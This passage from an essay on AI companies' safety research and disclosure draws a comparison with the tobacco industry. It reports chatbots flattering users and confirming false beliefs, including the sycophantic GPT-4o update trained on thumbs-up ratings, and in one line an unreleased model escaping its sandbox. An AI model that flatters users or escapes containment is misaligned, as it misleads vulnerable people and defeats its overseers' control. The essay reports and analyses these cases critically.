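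Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. They said executives repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips, and one said this had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

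The sources were anonymous, and the promise was vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 5 percent a year for four years or a small amount at first and most of it in the last year. If it meant the latter, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, though it is hard to see how it could have kept it after that. The promise brought OpenAI good publicity in 2023, before the company would have had to fulfil it.

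OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing the models it was developing more than theories of how to make future ones safe. There is a respectable scientific argument for this emphasis, since researchers can check their ideas against a model they have. The emphasis also favours the research most likely to improve the next product.

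OpenAI moved resources to safety in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. By then the danger had become a practical problem for the company. OpenAI nevertheless started training its more powerful new model ten days after the article appeared.

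### Safety methods kept from competitors

If safety helps sell a product, a developer also has a reason to keep its best safety methods to itself. The cigarette makers agreed in 1953 not to compete on safety, but AI developers do compete on it, so one of them might disclose a danger without sharing how to fix it. People using a competitor's model could then be hurt by a fault the developer already knew how to fix, even though it had not suppressed a hazard finding.

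*On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives for it besides protecting a selling point. A developer might hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it. It might also hold back research on a problem it can't solve, because publishing it could make the developer look bad. The second motive is closer to that of the tobacco companies, because the developer would be hiding the hazard itself.

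The essay expresses confidence that the leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. Good research takes a long time to write up. Publishing some of it would help criminals get around a model's safeguards, or help a careless competitor build a more powerful model. An outsider who sees only that a paper is missing can't tell these reasons from commercial ones.

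Staff accounts differ between companies and within them. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, and that much of it dealt with practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research on extinction risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. These statements can all be true, since they concern different research and different people.

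In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that the company lets its staff publish quite freely, and one said in 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost. Both said it does not publish everything. These are employees' accounts, but Anthropic has published Constitutional AI, a training method that any competitor can copy.

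Demand for safety from customers and regulators can lead companies to hoard safety data, as it has among makers of self-driving cars. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the essay describes, people in that industry said their companies guarded crash data because safety knowledge gave them an edge. One called data "the new gold". A car maker must persuade regulators that its vehicles are safe before it can put them on the road, so a company that solves a safety problem before its competitors can start selling sooner.

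Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI can share such knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025 they agreed to use it to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. The public description of the agreement does not appear to cover methods for dealing with these problems, and those methods are what would be most valuable to a competitor.

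## OpenAI's economic and social research, and the studies that are not done

AI developers have less reason to publish research on AI's economic and social effects than research that makes a model more reliable. An estimate of how many jobs a model could replace, or how much electricity it uses, gives the developer nothing to sell, and critics can quote it. Selective disclosure means that a company publishes some findings about harm and withholds others according to its interest. The clearest reported case at an AI developer concerns OpenAI's research on these economic and social effects.

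### The reports about OpenAI

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as estimates of the jobs it could replace. Wired's sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to Particle.news (*OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*). They spoke anonymously and said the company preferred to release favourable findings, according to Windows Central. At least two members of the economic research team had resigned in the months before.

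One of them was Tom Cunningham, an economist who had helped write OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. He left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish, and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, in which he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". His move to METR is public, but Wired learned of the message from anonymous sources.

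The team's position in the company makes the complaint somewhat plausible. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, runs the economic research and reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is a political strategist who once worked for President Clinton and has a reputation for damage control. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

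OpenAI replied that its economists still publish rigorous analysis useful for policy. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions to AI's problems as well as identify them.

The journalist Jasmine Sun made a more specific charge in the *New York Times* in April 2026. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a newsletter commentary on her essay, recounts that several sources told her Lehane had ended or sidelined research on five subjects:

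- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the difference between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT steers its users' career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts.

Sun interviewed more than 50 people for the essay, according to her *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026). Saunders notes that Sun named most of the people she quoted, but her sources for the five studies all insisted on anonymity. Lehane replied on the record: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." By Saunders' account, he did not deny that OpenAI had set some research aside, and presented this as a preference for a certain kind of work. Sun's sources instead described a policy of releasing nothing about a problem until OpenAI had a solution.

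The policy that Sun's sources described would be much stricter than the advice in Kwon's memo. A company can follow Kwon's advice and still publish bad news while it looks for a remedy. Under the stricter policy, the public would wait longest to hear about the problems that are hardest to solve.

The two reports support each other, though some of the same people may have spoken to both journalists. Nobody has published a document about any of the five studies. Saunders writes in one place that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the studies and in another that he "deprioritized" them, and a deprioritized study may still be published. The safest reading is that OpenAI gave these subjects less support than some of its researchers wanted, and that a political executive had a say in that decision.

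Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made an earlier complaint under his own name when he left in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company was so high-profile, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. His account suggests that the company was cautious because it was famous, more than that it planned to hide anything, although a cautious review can keep a finding from the public just as effectively.

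If the reports are right, OpenAI's motive was closer to Exxon's than to the tobacco lawyers'. The lawyers who restricted research for the cigarette makers and for Meta were worried about lawsuits, whereas Lehane's job is dealing with governments and public opinion.

OpenAI acknowledges that AI could put people out of work. About three weeks before Sun's essay, it published a 13-page policy paper that proposed a 32-hour working week, a public wealth fund and extra help for workers that would start automatically once measures of job loss passed a set level. Like the executives' warnings of extinction, this admission is general and doesn't commit the company to any figure about its own product. The automatic help would also require somebody to measure the job losses.

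OpenAI has also studied at least one of the five subjects. In 2025 it published a large study of ChatGPT use with the Harvard economist David Deming, and said the study showed, among other things, that the gender gap in use was shrinking. The company may have thought one study was enough. But if it stopped measuring the gap after a favorable result, the public would have only that result, even if the gap later widened.

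### Studies that leave no document

Studies that OpenAI dropped or never began may be examples of undone science. Scott Frickel, David Hess and their co-authors did much to establish that term in a 2010 paper, where they used it for research that goes unfunded or unfinished even though social movements or other civic groups think it worth doing. Most possible questions have never been studied, so the term is useful only where an identifiable group needs the answer. Frickel and his co-authors also argued that the gaps are systematic, because governments, companies and universities set research agendas, and the people who need the answers often have little influence over them. Such gaps can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

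The environmental study fits the definition well. Saunders points out that towns in Maine, Pennsylvania and Ohio have been arguing over whether to allow new data centres, using utility companies' filings and consultants' projections. Legislators in five states relied on much the same evidence when they passed laws on who pays for the centres' power. Figures from OpenAI would have given both sides better evidence, though they would not have settled the arguments.

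Undone science is harder to expose than a hidden result, because a court cannot order a company to hand over a study it never did. Disclosure laws do little to help, since they mostly concern catastrophic risks and do not require developers to study how AI affects jobs or electricity.

Usually the only evidence of an abandoned study is the person who proposed it or was told by a manager to stop, and perhaps some messages. At Meta, researchers complained in writing, and a lawsuit made the complaints public. At OpenAI, the public knows only what staff were willing to tell journalists, and talking to outsiders may have become riskier since. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers for what it called serious breaches of its rules on sensitive information. They said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers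 Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the firings as a sign that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Even if OpenAI was right about the three, their former colleagues now have more reason to keep quiet about an abandoned study.

Some of the five OpenAI projects may not strictly be undone science. Saunders reads Sun's essay as suggesting that the company produced long-run forecasts and decided not to publish them, which would be ordinary withholding. His descriptions of what the other studies would have measured are largely guesses, and no outsider knows how far any of those studies had got.

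### What AI companies published from 2020 to 2025

Another way to look for undone science is to count what companies publish and see which subjects are scarce. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched a public research database for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", then added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but left out system cards.

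To find the papers on safety and reliability, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", which removed about half of the collection. An OpenAI model then checked the rest and cut it to 1,178 papers. A model also assigned each of these to one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract. The companies' papers increasingly dealt with alignment and with testing, mostly of models not yet in use. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias.

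For harms after release, the team separately searched the whole collection for keywords in eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, and behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. It counted papers by authorship, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper. On this measure, 67 company papers, or 4 percent, touched at least one of the eight areas. Only six of them concerned behaviour, and neither the companies nor the universities had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

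The 4 percent is a share of all of the companies' papers on generative AI, including those only about making models work better, so it does not mean that 96 percent of their safety research ignored harm to the public.

The figure for universities was 6 percent. Universities had no chatbot to protect and still published little on these subjects, which is evidence against blaming the gap on commercial interest. Strauss and colleagues would answer that universities lack the data, because only the companies can see how people use their products. They also attribute part of the gap to researchers' beliefs. Much alignment research grew out of fear that a future AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself, and people who hold that view tend to study the model more than its customers. Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16 percent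 compared with 12 percent.

The keyword search is crude. A paper on using a chatbot to analyse company accounts counts towards finance even if it has nothing to do with harm, and only 18 percent of the finance papers were also safety papers. A study of lonely users that never mentioned addiction, persuasion or flattery would probably not count. The collection is also missing some papers, including the final version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most cited in the field. After the adjustment for authorship, it contains only 62 papers from Anthropic and 64 from OpenAI, so a few new ones could change either company's record considerably.

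A count of published papers can show where research is scarce, but other evidence is needed to tell whether a company suppressed a study or nobody thought of doing it.

### Two unwelcome findings from Anthropic

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators released two studies on how AI affects its users. Strauss and colleagues' count ended too early to include them. Both studies contained results that a company selling an AI assistant might not want.

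For the first, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead someone astray because Claude confirmed a false belief, made a moral judgement that the user should have made, or took over a personal decision. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger Claude model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" and summarised groups of similar cases.

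Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they really were prophets or victims of a conspiracy. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this severe risk. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

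The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, about one in 5,500, users had done something that did not reflect their values, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Saunders describes users who hand over their most personal decisions and later regret it, which makes this sound much more common than it was. He quotes one user as saying "You made me do stupid things", but the line comes from a model's summary of about 50 cases, and the researchers say quotations in such summaries are illustrative, not verbatim.

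The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

The most awkward result for Anthropic was that, in feedback submitted by users, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, also sometimes favoured the riskier answer, even though it was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. A company that trains its chatbot to please users in the short term could therefore make the problem worse. Risky conversations also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released two new models. The researchers could not tell whether the new models caused the increase or whether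 different people had begun to send feedback.

One weakness is that Claude was judging Claude. The researchers compared its ratings with people's ratings, and more than 95 percent were within one step of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-step scale, since a model could rate every moderate case as mild and still pass.

The second study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), was a randomised trial of how well programmers learned a new tool with and without AI. The participants were 52 engineers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python weekly for at least a year. Each completed two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to all of them, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, which had 14 questions according to DevClass (2026).

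The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group spent about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. InfoQ (2026) reported that the AI group scored 17 percent lower, but the gap was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.

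Participants who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the better ones may have been more inclined to ask questions, so the scores don't show that programmers would do better by asking for explanations. A small trial with one unfamiliar library also cannot show how AI affects a programmer's skills over several years.

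Programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers, and their employers would like to hear that AI saves time and doesn't harm trainees. The trial's results were less favorable on both points than those employers might have hoped. Together, the two studies count against the theory that Anthropic talks about future catastrophes to avoid discussing its current users.

These studies do not show that Anthropic would publish any result, however damaging. The programming result presumably also applies to its competitors' assistants, so it gives customers no reason to switch. The study of conversations concerns Claude specifically, but its headline figures are low enough to reassure many readers. Saunders also argues that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad results, and that it chooses what to release in other areas. In April 2026, for example, the results of an internal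 employee survey became public through a leak.

These studies also had large gaps in what they could detect. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations because of privacy restrictions, so they could not follow one person for months and watch dependence develop. They also covered only consumers. Strauss and colleagues had already complained in 2025 that Clio, the privacy-preserving tool behind this research, left out the businesses that build Claude into their own products. Privacy is a good reason not to track users without their knowledge, but Anthropic could ask volunteers to join a longer study. Outsiders have no list of studies that Anthropic's researchers proposed but did not get to do, so they cannot tell whether the company has turned down anything like OpenAI's five.

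### Innocent explanations for the missing studies

OpenAI may have had too few people to do everything, but that would not explain why it favoured studies with welcome findings, as Wired's sources said it did. TechBriefly (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report, based on ten current and former employees, that the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, so economists were not the only researchers affected. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who left, said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. A shortage of staff should delay welcome and unwelcome studies alike, however, and it does not explain why the head of global affairs, rather than a research manager, would choose between them.

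Lehane's remark about applied physics suggests a different explanation, that the studies were too speculative to be useful. This is most plausible for the long-run forecasts. Even Saunders, who is critical of OpenAI throughout, concedes that it may be premature to forecast the distant economic effects of a three-year-old technology. The explanation is not very plausible for studies of how ChatGPT use differs between men and women, or between cities and the countryside, because these mostly involve counting users. OpenAI had already reported on the gender gap once, so it evidently thought the method good enough in 2025.

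Other institutions may also be better placed to do some of this work, and people may trust their results more. Deming is building a regular tracker of AI use and its effects on American jobs with different colleagues, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Researchers can also study how programmers learn without any company's help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a public website for programming contests from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of two competitions that ban AI. The results were consistent with such competitions admitting people who use AI to support their practice and screening out those who use it to replace practice.

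This is a good answer for only some of OpenAI's five subjects. A survey could compare urban and rural use reasonably well. To study career advice, outsiders could pose as different students, ask ChatGPT the same question and compare the replies, but they could not see what real students ask or whether they follow the advice.

The absence of the environmental study is the hardest of the five to explain innocently. The subject is concrete, and outsiders are badly placed to study it. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from other companies and may not have complete figures for electricity and water use, but it knows far better than anyone else how much computation an average ChatGPT query takes.

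## OpenAI's research on distressed and dependent ChatGPT users

OpenAI has published research on another unwelcome subject, how ChatGPT affects lonely and distressed people. Of the hazards AI developers study, this one most resembles smoking, because the heaviest users seem to fare worst. Protecting them could therefore mean getting them to use ChatGPT less.

### Warnings before ChatGPT existed

OpenAI's staff argued about the danger to distressed and dependent users in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. An app called Replika was using the company's language model to offer artificial friends, and some customers said they needed theirs to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees thought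 adults should be free to use such an app. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount this history in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Krueger told them that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But the 2020 debate was about a companionship app, so it is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected a general assistant to have the same effect.

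OpenAI began studying users' attachment to ChatGPT in 2024. That May it introduced advanced voice mode, which let people talk to ChatGPT aloud and hear it sigh and pause for breath. Some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

### The study with MIT

In autumn 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and the MIT Media Lab ran a two-part study. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first part, which looked at existing ChatGPT users. The researchers compared "power users", who had been among the thousand heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, with a random sample of other voice users. A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses. In both groups, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

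The researchers also had a language model check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. These people would barely show up in an average across all users.

The second part was a trial, which 981 of the 2,539 people who joined completed. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly gave each person a text version, a voice version with a neutral, professional manner, or a voice version with a warmer, more engaging manner. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal topic, or whatever they liked, which made nine conditions in all. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people,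 emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. The researchers had suspected that voice would be more engaging. The advantage of voice faded with heavier use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

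The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The association was modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in contact with other people, so differences in use can account for only about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

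The trial can't show that heavy use caused any of this. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Those who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more, so socialising less may partly have led to heavier use. On average, participants were a little less lonely by the end of the month but saw less of other people. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, the time of year could explain both changes.

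A more important limit for judging the danger is how little participants used ChatGPT. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The people whose crises the *Times* later investigated often talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day, and the trial provides very little evidence about the effects of such heavy use, good or bad.

OpenAI and MIT published all this research, including its weaknesses, in March 2025. Meta also considered its Project Mercury research flawed, but published none of it. Phang and colleagues even wrote that a model's creators might have an incentive to exploit users' emotions.

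OpenAI published the study but took longer to act on it. The safety researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did nothing with the idea for months, until it heard how badly some users had been affected. The objection was reasonable, but it was a poor reason to reject a reminder that the company could easily have tried and removed if it didn't help.

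### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In the month the study appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. A month later, OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering.

OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic by accident, while trying to learn from users' feedback. During reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. For an April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal,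 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company then gave it to a small share of users, who preferred its answers. According to four employees, these users were also more likely to come back the next day, and the product team had come to treat return visits as an important measure of success. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said the new one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have shown whether they were right, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but did not use that research in its release decisions.

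OpenAI followed the users' ratings and completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately began complaining about the model's absurd flattery. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

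OpenAI published its longer account on 2 May. It called the release "the wrong call", disclosed its own testers' reservations, and warned that such a model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive acts. It also promised to let problems of this kind block a release even when the numbers looked good. A cigarette maker of the 1960s would probably not have published anything similar within a week.

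OpenAI's account is still gentler on the company than its employees' account. OpenAI wrote that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing, but OpenAI's version would leave a reader thinking the warning was vaguer than it was. OpenAI also reported that users had liked the update, but it did not mention that the update brought them back more often.

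OpenAI also didn't explain that the version it restored, from late March, had a similar fault. It described that version as having "more balanced responses", although Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept offering a model with a known fault to hundreds of millions of people because going back further would have lost the March version's gains over its predecessor in mathematics, science and coding. The decision resembles those of tobacco companies, except that OpenAI's chief executive had admitted the fault in public.

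Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Several families have sued. The cases show that the danger went beyond annoying flattery, though not how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

### The October 2025 figures

In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign propaganda and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. On 27 October the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The figures below apply those estimates to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

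| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added together. They are also rough, because a system that catches many cases of something this rare will also produce false alarms, and it will still miss some people. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that the company might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. But that range covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs in a particular week.

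The figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Among 800 million people, many will be in crisis in any week whatever software they use. Comparing the autumn rates with those from the spring, when the chatbot was at its most flattering, would give better evidence of the product's effect, but OpenAI published no rates for the spring.

The company released the figures when it announced an improved version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. It estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65 to 80 percent. On its hardest test conversations about severe mental illness, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version. OpenAI had picked these conversations because its models handled them badly, and it had also defined what counted as a good answer. Outside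 clinicians, who agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford also judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

This timing fits what Jasmine Sun's sources said about OpenAI's economic and social research, that the company preferred to say nothing about a problem until it had a solution. The MIT study is an exception, because OpenAI published it without a remedy. But the study reported correlations among a few thousand people, which were harder to turn into headlines than the numbers in the October post.

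### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates of distress for its users as a whole. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, puts the number of users at 1.2 billion. At the old rates, about 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. The true numbers could be much lower if the newer models handle distress better, but only OpenAI can check this.

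OpenAI did release its first figures on teenagers that month. They spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring, but OpenAI's own study had found that averages hide the people most at risk. The 2 percent figure is more useful for that reason, and would be more so if OpenAI had also reported how those teenagers were faring.

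OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays this from Reuters in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) and adds that the company took it as a sign that its measures were working. Many of those conversations might have ended then anyway, and OpenAI would have to compare them with similar conversations without a reminder to find out. If the reminders do work, that would also confirm that protecting users can reduce use.

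On the same day, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. The institute's testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that the link can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of such conversations had triggered alerts. The delay may well explain some of the failures, but a parent could easily assume that the alerts worked as soon as the accounts were linked.

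An employee leaked a more awkward finding. On 29 November 2026, the *New York Times* reported on an internal OpenAI document, according to which about 15 percent of conversations sought life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. In *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, Faisal (2026) writes that the company's researchers warned in the document that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. OpenAI may have been planning to publish the work, but so far outsiders know of this finding about a present harm only from the leak. Anthropic had published its own unflattering results on the same subject ten months earlier.

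### Growth targets and the safer chatbot

When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. He said users could choose its personality and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

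That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

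This is the best evidence of a conflict between safety and growth at OpenAI. Managers believed that a safety improvement had made the product less appealing, and they set a growth target in the same announcement. It is not evidence that they reversed the improvement, since the updated GPT-5 that handled distress better came out at about the same time. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But people also return to products they can't stop using, and no one can tell which reason applies from a count of daily users alone.

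Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should behave, left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure said the company had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not comment. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint of a *Financial Times* report, does not explain why they called the mission impossible. The task may have been too hard for anyone, or the company may have withheld what she needed.

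In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests from the users most attached to it, after backing down from an earlier attempt. OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The company lost little business, though these were probably some of its most devoted customers. In May it introduced a feature that lets adult users name someone for the company to alert if the user seems at risk of self-harm. In June OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented people's increasingly frequent use of ChatGPT as good news.

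### How closely this follows the tobacco pattern

The tobacco industry behaviour that OpenAI most clearly shared was a reluctance to investigate possible harm. OpenAI had discussed emotional dependence in 2020, but it first studied it among its own users in 2024, and its release process had no test for sycophancy in April 2025. Lawyers or executives reportedly blocked such work at Meta, but no one has produced evidence that they did so at OpenAI. Neglect by a company that was growing very fast would explain the delay just as well as deliberate avoidance, though it would have left users no better protected.

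The omissions from the May 2025 account and the leaked document on life advice are some sign of selective disclosure, but there is no outright denial of the kind that defined the tobacco case. Altman's claim in October 2025 that the company had mitigated the serious problems was optimistic, but within two weeks OpenAI published its estimates of distressed users, which gave critics stronger evidence than anything outsiders had collected. The AI companies' private files could still change this assessment, as the tobacco companies' files did.

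OpenAI could also make its product safer without losing its customers, which the cigarette makers could not. Nicotine kept smokers buying, so a company that removed it would have lost them. Turley feared that the safer chatbot would lose users too, but ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion in the following year. Some of that growth may have depended on making the chatbot friendlier again, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much time the most dependent users now spend with it.

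## Lawsuits that use developers' own statements as evidence

Fear of lawsuits explains much of how cigarette makers handled their research. Because of it, they gave their lawyers control over grants, and according to one of Liggett's scientists, it kept the company's safer cigarette off the market. AI developers now face lawsuits too. Four years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI is defending dozens of private cases and suits by nine US states. The plaintiffs' lawyers rely heavily on what the company has published, which may give developers a reason to publish less.

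### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

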